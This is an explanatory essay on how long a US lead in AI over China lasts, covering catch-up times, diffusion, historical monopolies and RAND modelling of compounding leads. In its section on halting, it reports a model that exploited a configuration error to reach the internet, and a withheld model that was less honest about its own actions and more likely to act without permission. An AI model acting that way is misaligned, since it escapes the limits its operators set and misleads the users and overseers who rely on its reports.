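# How long a lead in AI lasts when rivals can wait and catch up

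## What a lead is and how it can be measured

A lead in artificial intelligence is the gap between the company or country with the most capable system (the leader) and those that trail it (the followers). Most discussion concerns the United States and China. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot some months behind.

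How long such a lead lasts became a practical question in 2026, when the heads of several leading American companies called for slower development on safety grounds. Whether they can slow down without losing their lead depends on how soon a rival would catch up. A rival six months behind would not necessarily catch up six months after the leader stopped. *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for American regulation by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts China four to eight months behind but estimates that it would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up can also take less time than the present gap. In a scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), a follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Both figures come from judgment and modelling, since no leading country has ever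 halted, but they show that the time needed to catch up also depends on how the follower has been making its progress.

### From a gap in points to a lead in months

The capability gap is the distance between leader and follower on some scale of what their systems can do. Testing organisations build such scales by giving every model the same tests and combining the scores. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the best public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, a gap of 18 points. One can convert this gap to months by finding the date when the leader's best model scored 47. The time since that date is the raw lead, also called the calendar lag.

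The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

The conversion is tricky because a leader does not climb the scale at a steady rate. In the scenario Gan uses, AI speeds up AI research, and the leader takes about fifteen months to climb the first half of the scale and about three to climb the second. A follower that stays half the scale behind would trail by about fifteen months when the leader is at the midpoint and by about three when the leader is at the top.

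The measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. The Center found DeepSeek's model close to the top American ones in mathematics and well behind them in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. It also concluded that the American lead was growing, while Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady. The date assigned to each model matters too. Most comparisons use the public release date because outsiders can see it, but American companies often use their strongest models internally for months before release. To account for this, the ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months, a personal but sensible guess, to the usual estimate of the American lead.

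### Own research and diffusion

Some of a follower's progress comes from its own research and would happen without the leader. The rest, called diffusion, comes from the leader through papers, products, staff who change jobs, copying or theft. Much of the public argument is about one channel, distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after the racing cyclist who rides behind another to escape the wind. Unlike "copying", the term covers advantages that a follower gets even if nobody leaks anything. A company that trails by a few months already knows which techniques worked, and it can buy the same specialised training data once the price has dropped.

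All of this requires compute, the computing capacity used to train, study and run AI models. A follower may know exactly how the leader built a model and still lack the chips to build its equal. Open-weight models remove most of that obstacle, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most of the main Chinese developers release their best models this way, but the leading American companies do not. The American leaders can therefore use many of their Chinese followers' best models for free, while the followers have to learn from American models less directly.

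### Four times that are easy to confuse

Suppose a leader gains one level a month on some scale, passing level 10 in January 2030 and reaching level 16 in July. The follower has just reached level 10 in July and has also been gaining a level a month, but only a fifth of that gain comes from its own research. The rest comes from diffusion, which shrinks in proportion to the gap because the follower has less left to borrow as it catches up. The table shows the levels if the leader continues working after July and if it stops.

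| Date | Leader that works on | Its follower | Leader that halts in July 2030 | Its follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| July 2030 ("today") | 16 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| January 2031 | 22 | 16 | 16 | about 14 |
| July 2031 | 28 | 22 | 16 | 16 |

How long ago was the leader where the follower is now? Six months, and this is the raw lead.

Another way to measure the lead is by how long the follower will take to reach level 16, the leader's present level, while the leader keeps working. This is also six months, since the follower will reach that level in January 2031. The two measurements agree only because the follower keeps up its pace. If it lost access to chips tomorrow, it would still be six months behind today, but it would need more than six months to reach level 16.

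The counterfactual lead, or catch-up time, is how long the follower would take to make the same climb if the leader halted. Here it is twelve months. The follower gains about four levels in the first half-year and two in the second, because it has less left to borrow and must rely more on its own slow research. Gan defines this lead from the leader's side, as the number of months the leader could stand still and remain ahead.

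In the table, the follower reaches each of the leader's old positions exactly on schedule, but it never draws level because the leader is still moving. The gap between them is six levels on every date.

A leader can stay in front without moving at full speed. If the invented leader dropped to half its pace in July 2030, the gap would narrow to a little over two levels and settle there. If it dropped to a tenth, the follower would pass it in November 2031, somewhere between levels 17 and 18. Gan proves, for steady speeds, that a leader never loses first place if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, but eventually does if it moves more slowly and both carry on for long enough. Even a leader that stays above that speed narrows the gap by slowing down, which leaves it less time before the follower catches up if it later has to halt.

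The example deliberately makes the follower weak. If the follower had the leader's compute, a halt would set it back very little. It would have more chips than the leader had at the same level, and it would still have something to borrow, so it could retrace the leader's path faster than the leader first covered it. A raw lead of six months can therefore become a counterfactual lead of 4.4 months.

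People who write about AI often move between these times without noticing. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about where American ones scored six and a half months ago, which is a raw lead. It then tells readers to expect the worrying abilities of today's best American model from China "about six months later", a forecast that is good only if Chinese developers keep their pace. In PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts Chinese models six months behind. In the same article, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment estimates that a Chinese company takes six to eighteen months to match the best new American model. The two men are estimating different quantities, though they sound as if they are giving rival estimates of the same one.

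Matching a new model also takes a minimum amount of time. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood all of the model's innovations on the day of release would have to train its own, which might take three months, and the leader would gain further ground in that time.

### A leader that stops and a leader that never was

The counterfactual lead applies to a hypothetical world in which the leader stops today but everything it has already made remains. Its papers are in print, its products are on sale, and its former employees remember what they learned.

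We can also imagine that the leader never existed and others developed the technology later. This comparison suits the question of how much a company or country has hastened AI as a whole, and it removes the leader's past work as well as its future work. The invented example shows how much the result can differ from that of a halt. After a halt in July 2030, the follower reaches level 16 in July 2031. If the leader and all its results are instead removed in January 2030, a follower at level 4, relying only on its own research, reaches level 16 in January 2035.

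That date is too late for any realistic case, because other developers would do part of the missing work and hire the people the leader would have hired. The error is larger when the field is more crowded. A leader with five close competitors speeds up progress less than a leader with none, even if both have the same lead over the follower in question.

The closest thing to an estimate for AI comes from ChinaTalk, which puts China six or seven months behind now, and thirteen or fourteen if it could not borrow from American advances. The larger number is based mainly on the American advantage in compute and on how much capability has risen with compute in the past. It is the raw lead in a world where the American industry still exists but its advances do not diffuse. It does not estimate when China would have built these systems if there had been no American industry.

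### Halting, slowing and holding back

Halting means stopping development, while holding back means keeping a finished system from the public as development continues. OpenAI did both in September 2026. It stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and resumed eleven days later, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest with users about its own actions than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company would focus on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

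When a leader stops development, a follower has a fixed target and can still learn from the leader's existing products. When the leader keeps developing but withholds a model, the target keeps moving and the follower has no new outputs to distil, although it may still get ideas through theft, gossip and departing staff. Withholding a model also makes the lead look smaller than it is if outsiders date models by their release.

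"Pacing", the current word for slowing AI development, has no settled meaning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) uses it to mean running research and development below maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. The AI Futures Project, however, includes a temporary ban on improving frontier models among its options for pacing. It would enforce the ban by, for example, making companies use all their compute to serve customers. The group concedes that the halt would be imperfect, because companies might stockpile training data for later and their engineers would go on making existing models cheaper to run.

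The distinction matters for deciding how much slowing is safe. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's view that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. The safe amount depends on the counterfactual lead for a complete stop and on the speed of the follower's own research for a partial slowdown, and the raw lead measures neither. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

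### Whose lead it is

Companies change rank much faster than countries do. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026, shortly after its release, and ninth by mid-September. American models ranked above it on both dates. A company may lead the next company by weeks while its country leads another country by many months.

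A halt also works differently in the two cases. In the comparison by Tom's Hardware, OpenAI, Google and Meta all score between Anthropic's 65 points and Kimi's 47. If Anthropic alone stopped, these American companies would probably pass it before any Chinese company did, and Chinese companies could keep borrowing from those that kept working. The supply of new things to borrow would run out, as it does in the invented example, only if all the American companies stopped together. Saying that "the leader" has a year to spare therefore means little unless we know who is supposed to stop.

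Comparisons of resources also depend on whether they are between countries or companies. Parrack puts American compute at about nine times China's, but a leading American company's at only about three and a half times that of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack also distinguishes the American lead in research, which is a few months, from the lead in compute, which is years. A country could fall behind at the frontier and still be able to run far more AI than the rival that passed it.

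### Three views of what happens next

Some writers, including those at the legal and policy site Lawfare, think leads shrink because knowledge is hard to contain and a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. Others think leads compound. The research institute RAND describes feedback loops between capability, deployment and reinvestment that could widen an early lead until rivals can no longer close it. Gan, ChinaTalk and the AI Futures Project each hold some version of a third view, that followers depend on the leader for much of their speed and lose some of it when the leader slows down.

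## The view that leads leak away

Arguments that a lead in AI must be short usually begin with how hard it is for a leader to keep what it learns secret. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that a leader that speeds up may also speed up its rivals.

Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that extra computation while answering would unlock new abilities, but OpenAI's rivals did not know whether the idea would work at scale. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that it did, and competitors redirected their work towards reasoning models now that they knew it could be done. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after o1.

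A leader therefore reveals something to its rivals by releasing a working product, even if it publishes nothing about how the product works. Leaders often publish their methods too. Google described the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson add that o1 changed what the United States and China were competing on. Much of the American lead had rested on chips, data and money, but o1 was a breakthrough in algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate for themselves.

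The four months between o1 and R1 are the time DeepSeek needed to match a public model, not the distance between the two companies.

Arbel and Tokson conclude that faster American progress will bring comparable Chinese systems sooner. That can be true without shortening the American lead. In the previous section's invented example, the follower gains a fifth of a level a month from its own research and borrows in proportion to the gap. Suppose the leader doubles its speed from one level a month to two and stays there. The follower eventually gains two levels a month as well, but it has to be further behind to borrow that much, so the gap settles at 13.5 levels instead of 6. In months, the lead grows only from 6 to 6.75. If the leader gains v levels a month, the lead settles at 7.5 × (1 − 0.2/v) months, so no steady speed will take it past seven and a half months.

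Real followers, unlike the hypothetical one, may lack the chips or skill to use what they learn if the leader gets too far ahead. The amount they borrow would then stop growing as the gap widens.

### Whether speed buys a durable lead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) makes a policy argument against the same idea. Governments that drop safety rules to move faster are betting that the extra speed can give them a lead that rivals cannot quickly close, which Abiri calls the durable lead assumption. If it is false, a country that gives up oversight accepts permanent risks in return for a temporary benefit.

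Abiri's evidence comes mostly from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024 the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity at the time, and its private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

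These figures may overstate the convergence. By the end of 2024 the best models were close to full marks on both exams, and models that get nearly everything right score alike however much they differ on harder work. Abiri's numbers are good evidence that Chinese developers quickly reach levels that American ones have already reached, but weak evidence that they will draw level while the Americans keep improving.

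Abiri argues that falling costs are perhaps the most important reason leads erode. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. DeepSeek reportedly trained its rival to o1 for $6 million when American competitors were spending roughly $100 million, although Abiri concedes that DeepSeek's total development cost was probably much higher. But the same cheaper methods that let a follower reach last year's frontier on a small budget can also help a leader with ten times the chips move the frontier further.

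Knowledge also spreads when people change jobs. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had earned their first degree in China, and many move between employers and countries. Abiri points out that trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements may protect particular facts but cannot stop people from taking their general skills to their next job.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a broader argument from earlier technologies in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota became as important as their companies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or does not. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly worse planes, but when it invented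 the atomic bomb, they had nothing comparable. Alexander expects AI to resemble the stealth bomber, so a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI rather than none.

This argument is mainly about what a lead is worth. Alexander allows one exception, in which AI improves itself so fast that a country six months ahead suddenly has technology far beyond its rival's. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even this advantage would last. They expect diminishing returns and think a follower would soon catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves.

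Alexander's examples also give little evidence of how long a lead lasts. Electricity and cars spread over decades, so a lead of six months and a lead of twenty years would both look temporary today. The evidence on duration comes from economists who measured it.

### How quickly companies imitate each other

In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured the time between the commercial introduction of 46 major product innovations in the United States and when competitors began to enter. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute the change largely to knowledge and skills moving more easily between companies, which reduced the pioneer's cost advantage. Growing markets also contributed.

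A handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), likewise concludes that both imitations and substitutes seem to arrive faster than they once did. It also warns that researchers define "first mover" differently and draw market boundaries more or less broadly. A competitor may enter a market with a product much worse than the pioneer's, so the 3.4 years are a minimum for the time a typical rival took to catch up.

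In 1981 the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first empirical study of what imitation costs. Mansfield explains in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that they took 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the American Northeast. They compared the innovator's spending and time with those of a legal imitator, counting everything from applied research to the start of manufacturing and marketing. Rivals had already imitated 34 products. For the other 14, the team relied on detailed estimates by the innovating companies.

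On average, an imitator spent 65% as much as the innovator and took 70% as long, but the results varied widely. For about half the products, the imitator took either longer than the innovator or less than 40% as long. For one product in seven, imitating cost at least as much as inventing, usually because the innovator had know-how, built up by developing and making related products, that its patents did not reveal.

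Patents gave limited protection. Within four years of launch, rivals had imitated 60% of the successful patented products. Companies estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, or by about 30% for prescription drugs, which a competent chemist could otherwise analyse and copy. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

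Mansfield's 1985 data from 100 American companies indicated that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how the product or process worked within about a year. However, companies take longer to use ideas than to learn of them. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* traced the spread of ideas through citations and found that the most common lag between companies was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

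Mansfield's two results together do not settle how long a lead lasts. Suppose an innovator needs five years from the first research to the first sale, and an imitator needs 70% of that, or three and a half years. An imitator that hears of the project after eighteen months and starts at once will finish at the same time as the innovator. One that waits until a year after the product goes on sale, when the details have leaked out, will finish four and a half years after the innovator. The early starter would probably be slower, since it has no finished product to copy. Even so, when a rival decides to start can matter more than how fast the information leaks.

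### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and dropped two more on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its first on August 29, 1949. The monopoly lasted just over four years, which was shorter than most people who tried to predict its length had expected.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of American wartime science, came close. During the war they advised the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. They hoped to prevent an arms race by having countries freely exchange all scientific information under an international body with access to every laboratory. In September 1945, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* gave an estimate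 of between four and twenty years. Stimson thought the date mattered much less than whether the Soviet Union would by then be a willing partner.

The historian Gordin collected many of the other forecasts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and the table converts some of them to dates. General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb. Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz were physicists.

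| Forecaster | Forecast made | Date expected for a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Stimson | September 1945 | 1949 to 1965 |
| Groves | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955, at a peacetime pace |
| Szilard | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | about 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

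Groves had more secret information than anyone else and made some of the worst forecasts. One of the secrets was that an Anglo-American trust under Groves controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Groves also believed the hard part of building a bomb was industrial. Executives whose companies had helped build the American plants agreed, and one of them thought the Soviets would need five years just to develop the barrier used in one type of plant. In 1948, as War on the Rocks recounts, Groves told the public that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb within a decade even with complete blueprints.

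The CIA's analysts made a similar mistake with more evidence. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how they used the American project as their timetable and treated Soviet uranium reserves as the main constraint. In 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments implied that the Soviets could be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts trusted prewar geological surveys instead. As late as August 24, 1949, they repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Houghton, another historian of the episode, describes 1953 as the consensus among American intelligence, scientists and the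 military, but the Soviets tested a bomb almost four years earlier.

Gordin thinks Groves correctly identified the main obstacles that would slow the Soviets down, which were the shortage of uranium, the ruined industry and the needs of civilians. But Groves did not allow for how far Stalin would go to overcome them. Stalin could direct a whole economy towards the bomb while the population stayed poor, seize factories in Central and Eastern Europe, and send prisoners to mine uranium in Central Asia.

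### What the spies and the explosion each contributed

Klaus Fuchs passed detailed information about Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, to the Soviet Union. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, used it to follow the same route as the Manhattan Project, according to The New York Review of Books. But Kurchatov could not tell colleagues where the ideas came from. He suggested promising lines of work in meetings and let the physicists do the research independently, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) account of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. They repeated much of the work but wasted less effort on dead ends.

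The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the spies saved the Soviet project about two years. The true saving may be smaller if, as Gordin believes, uranium and industry limited how fast the project could go. Even with a design two years early, the Soviets would then have spent part of that time waiting for material.

Public proof that the bomb worked seems to have spurred the Soviet programme more than espionage did. After years of good espionage, Soviet leaders were well informed about the Manhattan Project by the summer of 1945, yet Carnegie's account describes them as feeling no urgency even when the Americans were about to test. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin authorised a crash programme and let Kurchatov have anything it needed. Steury calls the certainty that a bomb could work an "incalculable advantage". Nobody seems to have estimated how many years it saved, but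 the order of events suggests that it mattered a great deal. Arbel and Tokson similarly claim that the release of o1 showed competitors where to direct their work but not how to do it.

The Soviet Union had the stolen information and knew that a bomb would work, but its crash programme still took four years, compared with three and a half for the Manhattan Project. By Mansfield's measure, that is about 115% of the innovator's time, well above the 70% average for industrial products. Gordin adds that no country since has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. The American lead was short largely because the Manhattan Project itself had been short. The Soviet Union could start in the right direction because of the leaks, but it still had to find the ore and build the factories.

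Arbel and Tokson argue that a country can win an arms race for good only by using its temporary advantage to disable its rival permanently, through conquest or threats. The United States had such an advantage for four years, when it alone had nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists observes that the West did not use that period for risky expansion, let alone preventive war.

### Leads that lasted in plain sight

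Public proof does not always bring rivals in quickly. In December 2015, SpaceX landed the first stage, or booster, of a Falcon 9 after it had helped send satellites into orbit. This large lower section of a rocket normally falls into the sea. Anyone could watch the landing on video, but no other developer landed an orbital rocket's booster until Blue Origin did so with its New Glenn in November 2025. By then, SpaceX had landed boosters more than 500 times, and its lead in reusable rockets had lasted almost ten years, more than twice as long as the atomic monopoly.

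Part of the explanation is that many rivals did not try to build reusable boosters. Europe's Ariane 6 and the American Vulcan, which both first flew in 2024, discard their boosters after each launch. Their builders expected too few launches a year to recover the cost of developing reusable ones, and governments that wanted their own launcher would buy one anyway.

Blue Origin did try, and it had an unusually good start. A month before SpaceX's landing, it had landed a smaller rocket that reached space but not orbit. It announced New Glenn in 2016 but needed nine years, because it had to develop a large engine and a new rocket before it could practise landing one. SpaceX had practised on boosters from paying customers' launches. Two Chinese rockets reached orbit in December 2025, but both lost their boosters during landing attempts.

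Extreme ultraviolet lithography is the other strong counterexample, and Arbel and Tokson raise it themselves. Lithography machines of this kind use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. They make the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and steer it with some of the smoothest mirrors ever made. The Dutch company ASML delivered its first experimental machines in 2006, and chipmakers began using its machines for mass production around 2019. No other company sells extreme ultraviolet machines. Nikon of Japan, a leading maker of earlier lithography machines, built experimental versions and gave up.

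Arbel and Tokson's explanation is that lithography and stealth aircraft depend on industrial capacity, huge investment and tacit knowledge, meaning manufacturing skill that people acquire by doing the work and cannot easily write down. They think AI is leakier because it spreads through papers, online access to models and researchers who change jobs. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the atomic bomb depended on the same things as lithography and stealth aircraft. In 1946 *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, listed among the country's advantages know-how that people could gain only by making the weapons. The United States and Britain also controlled nearly all the known uranium, which made the supply chain look secure, but the Soviet Union soon built a bomb anyway.

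A better explanation is what a follower could do without the new technology. Stalin accepted almost any sacrifice to get the bomb because it had no substitute, whereas a country without reusable boosters could still reach orbit on rockets that cost more per launch. This reverses the implication of Alexander's distinction. Because falling behind matters less in a technology that comes in degrees, a rival may feel little urgency to catch up, and the lead can last longer.

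Lithography fits this pattern only in part. Chinese chipmakers had less reason to build an alternative to ASML's machines while they could buy its older ones and have their most advanced chips made abroad, but export restrictions gave them more reason. By the end of 2025, a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had a prototype that generated the necessary light but had not yet produced working chips. The engineers had taken their knowledge with them, as Abiri would expect. However, ASML also relies on specialised suppliers that spent decades learning to make its lasers and mirrors, and hiring a few of its engineers does not reproduce those companies. Cost also matters, because a government can use a crude and extremely expensive bomb, but a chipmaker that competes on price has little use for a slow or unreliable lithography machine.

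AI has something in common with each of these cases. Rivals are already trying hard to compete in AI, whereas SpaceX's rivals largely stayed out. Ideas in AI spread quickly, and everyone can see from its products what is possible. But the chips that train and run the models come from factories that depend on ASML's machines, and a rival that learns a better training method still needs those chips. Arbel and Tokson accept that a lasting American lead, if there is one, may come from chip design, advanced lithography, data centres and electricity.

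## The view that leads compound

A leader can stay ahead even as its knowledge spreads to rivals, if it uses its lead to advance faster than they learn. A developer with the best AI can use it to help develop its next model. A country that uses AI more widely learns more about how to improve it and earns more money to spend on chips. If these gains are larger than what rivals gain from leaked knowledge, a small lead will grow, possibly until the rivals cannot catch up.

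Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, turns this argument into a mathematical model for RAND. The title adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. In Sytsma's purely economic version, a leader has a decisive advantage when its lead reinforces itself and the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter. The model describes a future economy with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any work a person can, and assumes that people keep it under control.

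### How a lead could feed on itself

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and four gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how productive their AI and other methods are. The deployment gap is the difference in how much work AI does. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centres and energy that AI runs on, and the capital gap covers other investment, such as factories. The gaps in technology, deployment and capital together determine the gap in income per person.

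These gaps affect one another. Using AI on a large scale shows its developers how to improve it, and better AI is worth using more widely. Higher income pays for more hardware, so an economy can run more AI. Meanwhile, the follower shrinks the gaps by learning the leader's methods, adopting AI itself and building its own data centres.

Sytsma's equations describe how the technology gap, T, and the deployment gap, D, change once the leader's initial head start is over, if hardware is plentiful. Each year, T changes by aT + bD, and D changes by cT + dD. The numbers a and d are the rates at which T and D would each change by themselves, and a negative rate means the gap shrinks. The number b measures how much deployment improves technology, and c measures how much deployment increases when technology improves. Both gaps eventually close only if a + d is negative and a × d is greater than b ×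 c.

For example, suppose the two gaps start at the same size and would each shrink by 20% a year on their own. If each also adds 10% of its size to the other every year, both shrink by 10% a year and the follower catches up. If each adds 30%, both grow by 10% a year, even though ideas leak to the follower as fast as before. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel.

The number a can also be positive, which means the technology gap widens by itself because better AI speeds up AI research. Sytsma calls this an intelligence-explosion dynamic. Any positive a makes the lead compound in the model, because d is always negative and so a × d is negative.

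Scarce hardware slows learning from use, since a leader can learn only from the AI it has the chips to run. But the leader also has more money to buy chips. Suppose the technology and hardware gaps would each shrink by 20% a year by themselves, and learning from use is set at 0.9, near the top of Sytsma's range. If other investment adjusts quickly, the lead compounds once the leader puts roughly an extra 3.6% of national income a year into AI infrastructure. Sytsma considers values from 0.3%, close to what the world now spends on cloud computing, to 10%, which would be a wartime mobilisation. Above the threshold, the hardware shortage protects the leader, because the poorer follower cannot afford to keep up.

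### What happened in the simulations

Nobody has measured most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random values from wide ranges. In each one, the leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then faded, and the simulation continued for 20 years.

In about 21% of the runs, the gaps tended to close. In another 28%, they widened slowly, and the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years. In the remaining 51%, the leader's income reached at least a hundred times the follower's, Sytsma's benchmark for extreme dominance.

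The length of the head start had little effect on whether a lead compounded. The gaps tended to close in 20% to 24% of runs whether the head start was three months or two years. A longer head start mainly made the gap more likely to reach a hundredfold within the 20 years. When investment responded quickly, 46% of runs reached that gap after a three-month head start and 62% after a two-year one. When investment responded slowly, 39% and 58% did. If the model is right, whether a lead compounds matters more than how many months ahead the leader is.

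In 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, the technology gap widened by itself. Reinvestment in hardware drove the hundredfold gap in another 80, and the flywheel alone drove it in only two, partly because a growing flywheel usually ran into a hardware shortage. In a newsletter summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to the hundredfold gap at about 10 years for the intelligence-explosion runs, some of which took only three, and about 14.5 years for the others.

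The 51% depends on the range of *a* used in the simulations, so it is not the probability that an AI leader will dominate. Sytsma drew values of *a* evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so in about five runs in eight, the technology gap was assumed to feed on itself. Nearly four-fifths of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about one in eighteen of the roughly 1,500 others.

The result therefore depends heavily on whether a is positive, and Sytsma's upper limit has little support. Sytsma assumes that AI software doubles its efficiency every six months and that automated research would make this four times as fast. Sytsma also assumes that half of the software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up survives leakage to rivals. Multiplied together, these figures imply that the leader pulls away by about 65% a year. But Sytsma then uses 65% as the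 rate at which the gap itself compounds, so the leader pulls away slowly at first and then faster and faster, an acceleration that nothing in the calculation supports.

At the fastest leakage rate Sytsma allows, the technology gap takes more than two years to halve. That rate may be realistic for a whole economy, but it looks slow for AI models, since DeepSeek followed o1 with its own reasoning model in only four months. Sytsma also acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, fewer leads would compound, and those that did would level off at some very large size.

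The simulations better support a narrower conclusion, that a follower may lack the income and hardware to use leaked ideas.

### Whether the follower can still stop it

Sytsma reran the simulations that had reached the hundredfold gap, with the follower acting once the leader's income was five times its own. Under one policy, full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's research and deployment. Under the other, ecosystem containment, the follower uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented the hundredfold gap by year 20.

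| Follower's policy | Strength | Runs where the technology gap feeds on itself | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial did not prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in the intelligence-explosion runs and 6.9 years in the others.

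Acting earlier helped most in runs with an intelligence explosion. Strong denial prevented the hundredfold gap in about a quarter of those runs if the follower acted early, more than twice the share when it waited until the gap was fivefold. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength, but the results only partly support this. In the other runs, waiting a while made strong denial only slightly less effective, and at the fivefold gap it worked three times as often as weak denial.

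The policies do poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because they are so mild. Even strong denial lowers *a* by only 0.06, and *a* can be as high as 0.50. To use denial, a real follower would also need some control over the leader's supplies, but China depends on American companies for advanced AI chips.

The model leaves out alliances and most trade, and it measures income rather than military power. A follower with nuclear weapons or powerful allies would have options not shown in the table.

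### Why the same number of months could be worth more

A lead might also become more valuable without getting any longer. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) started from the researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, but if progress were 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be worth as much. At 100 times as fast, about four months would be enough.

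By the same arithmetic, a six-month lead would equal 5 to 50 years of earlier progress. Kokotajlo gives 15 to 150 years, which does not follow from the multipliers. Six months would equal the 30-year lead only if progress were 60 times as fast.

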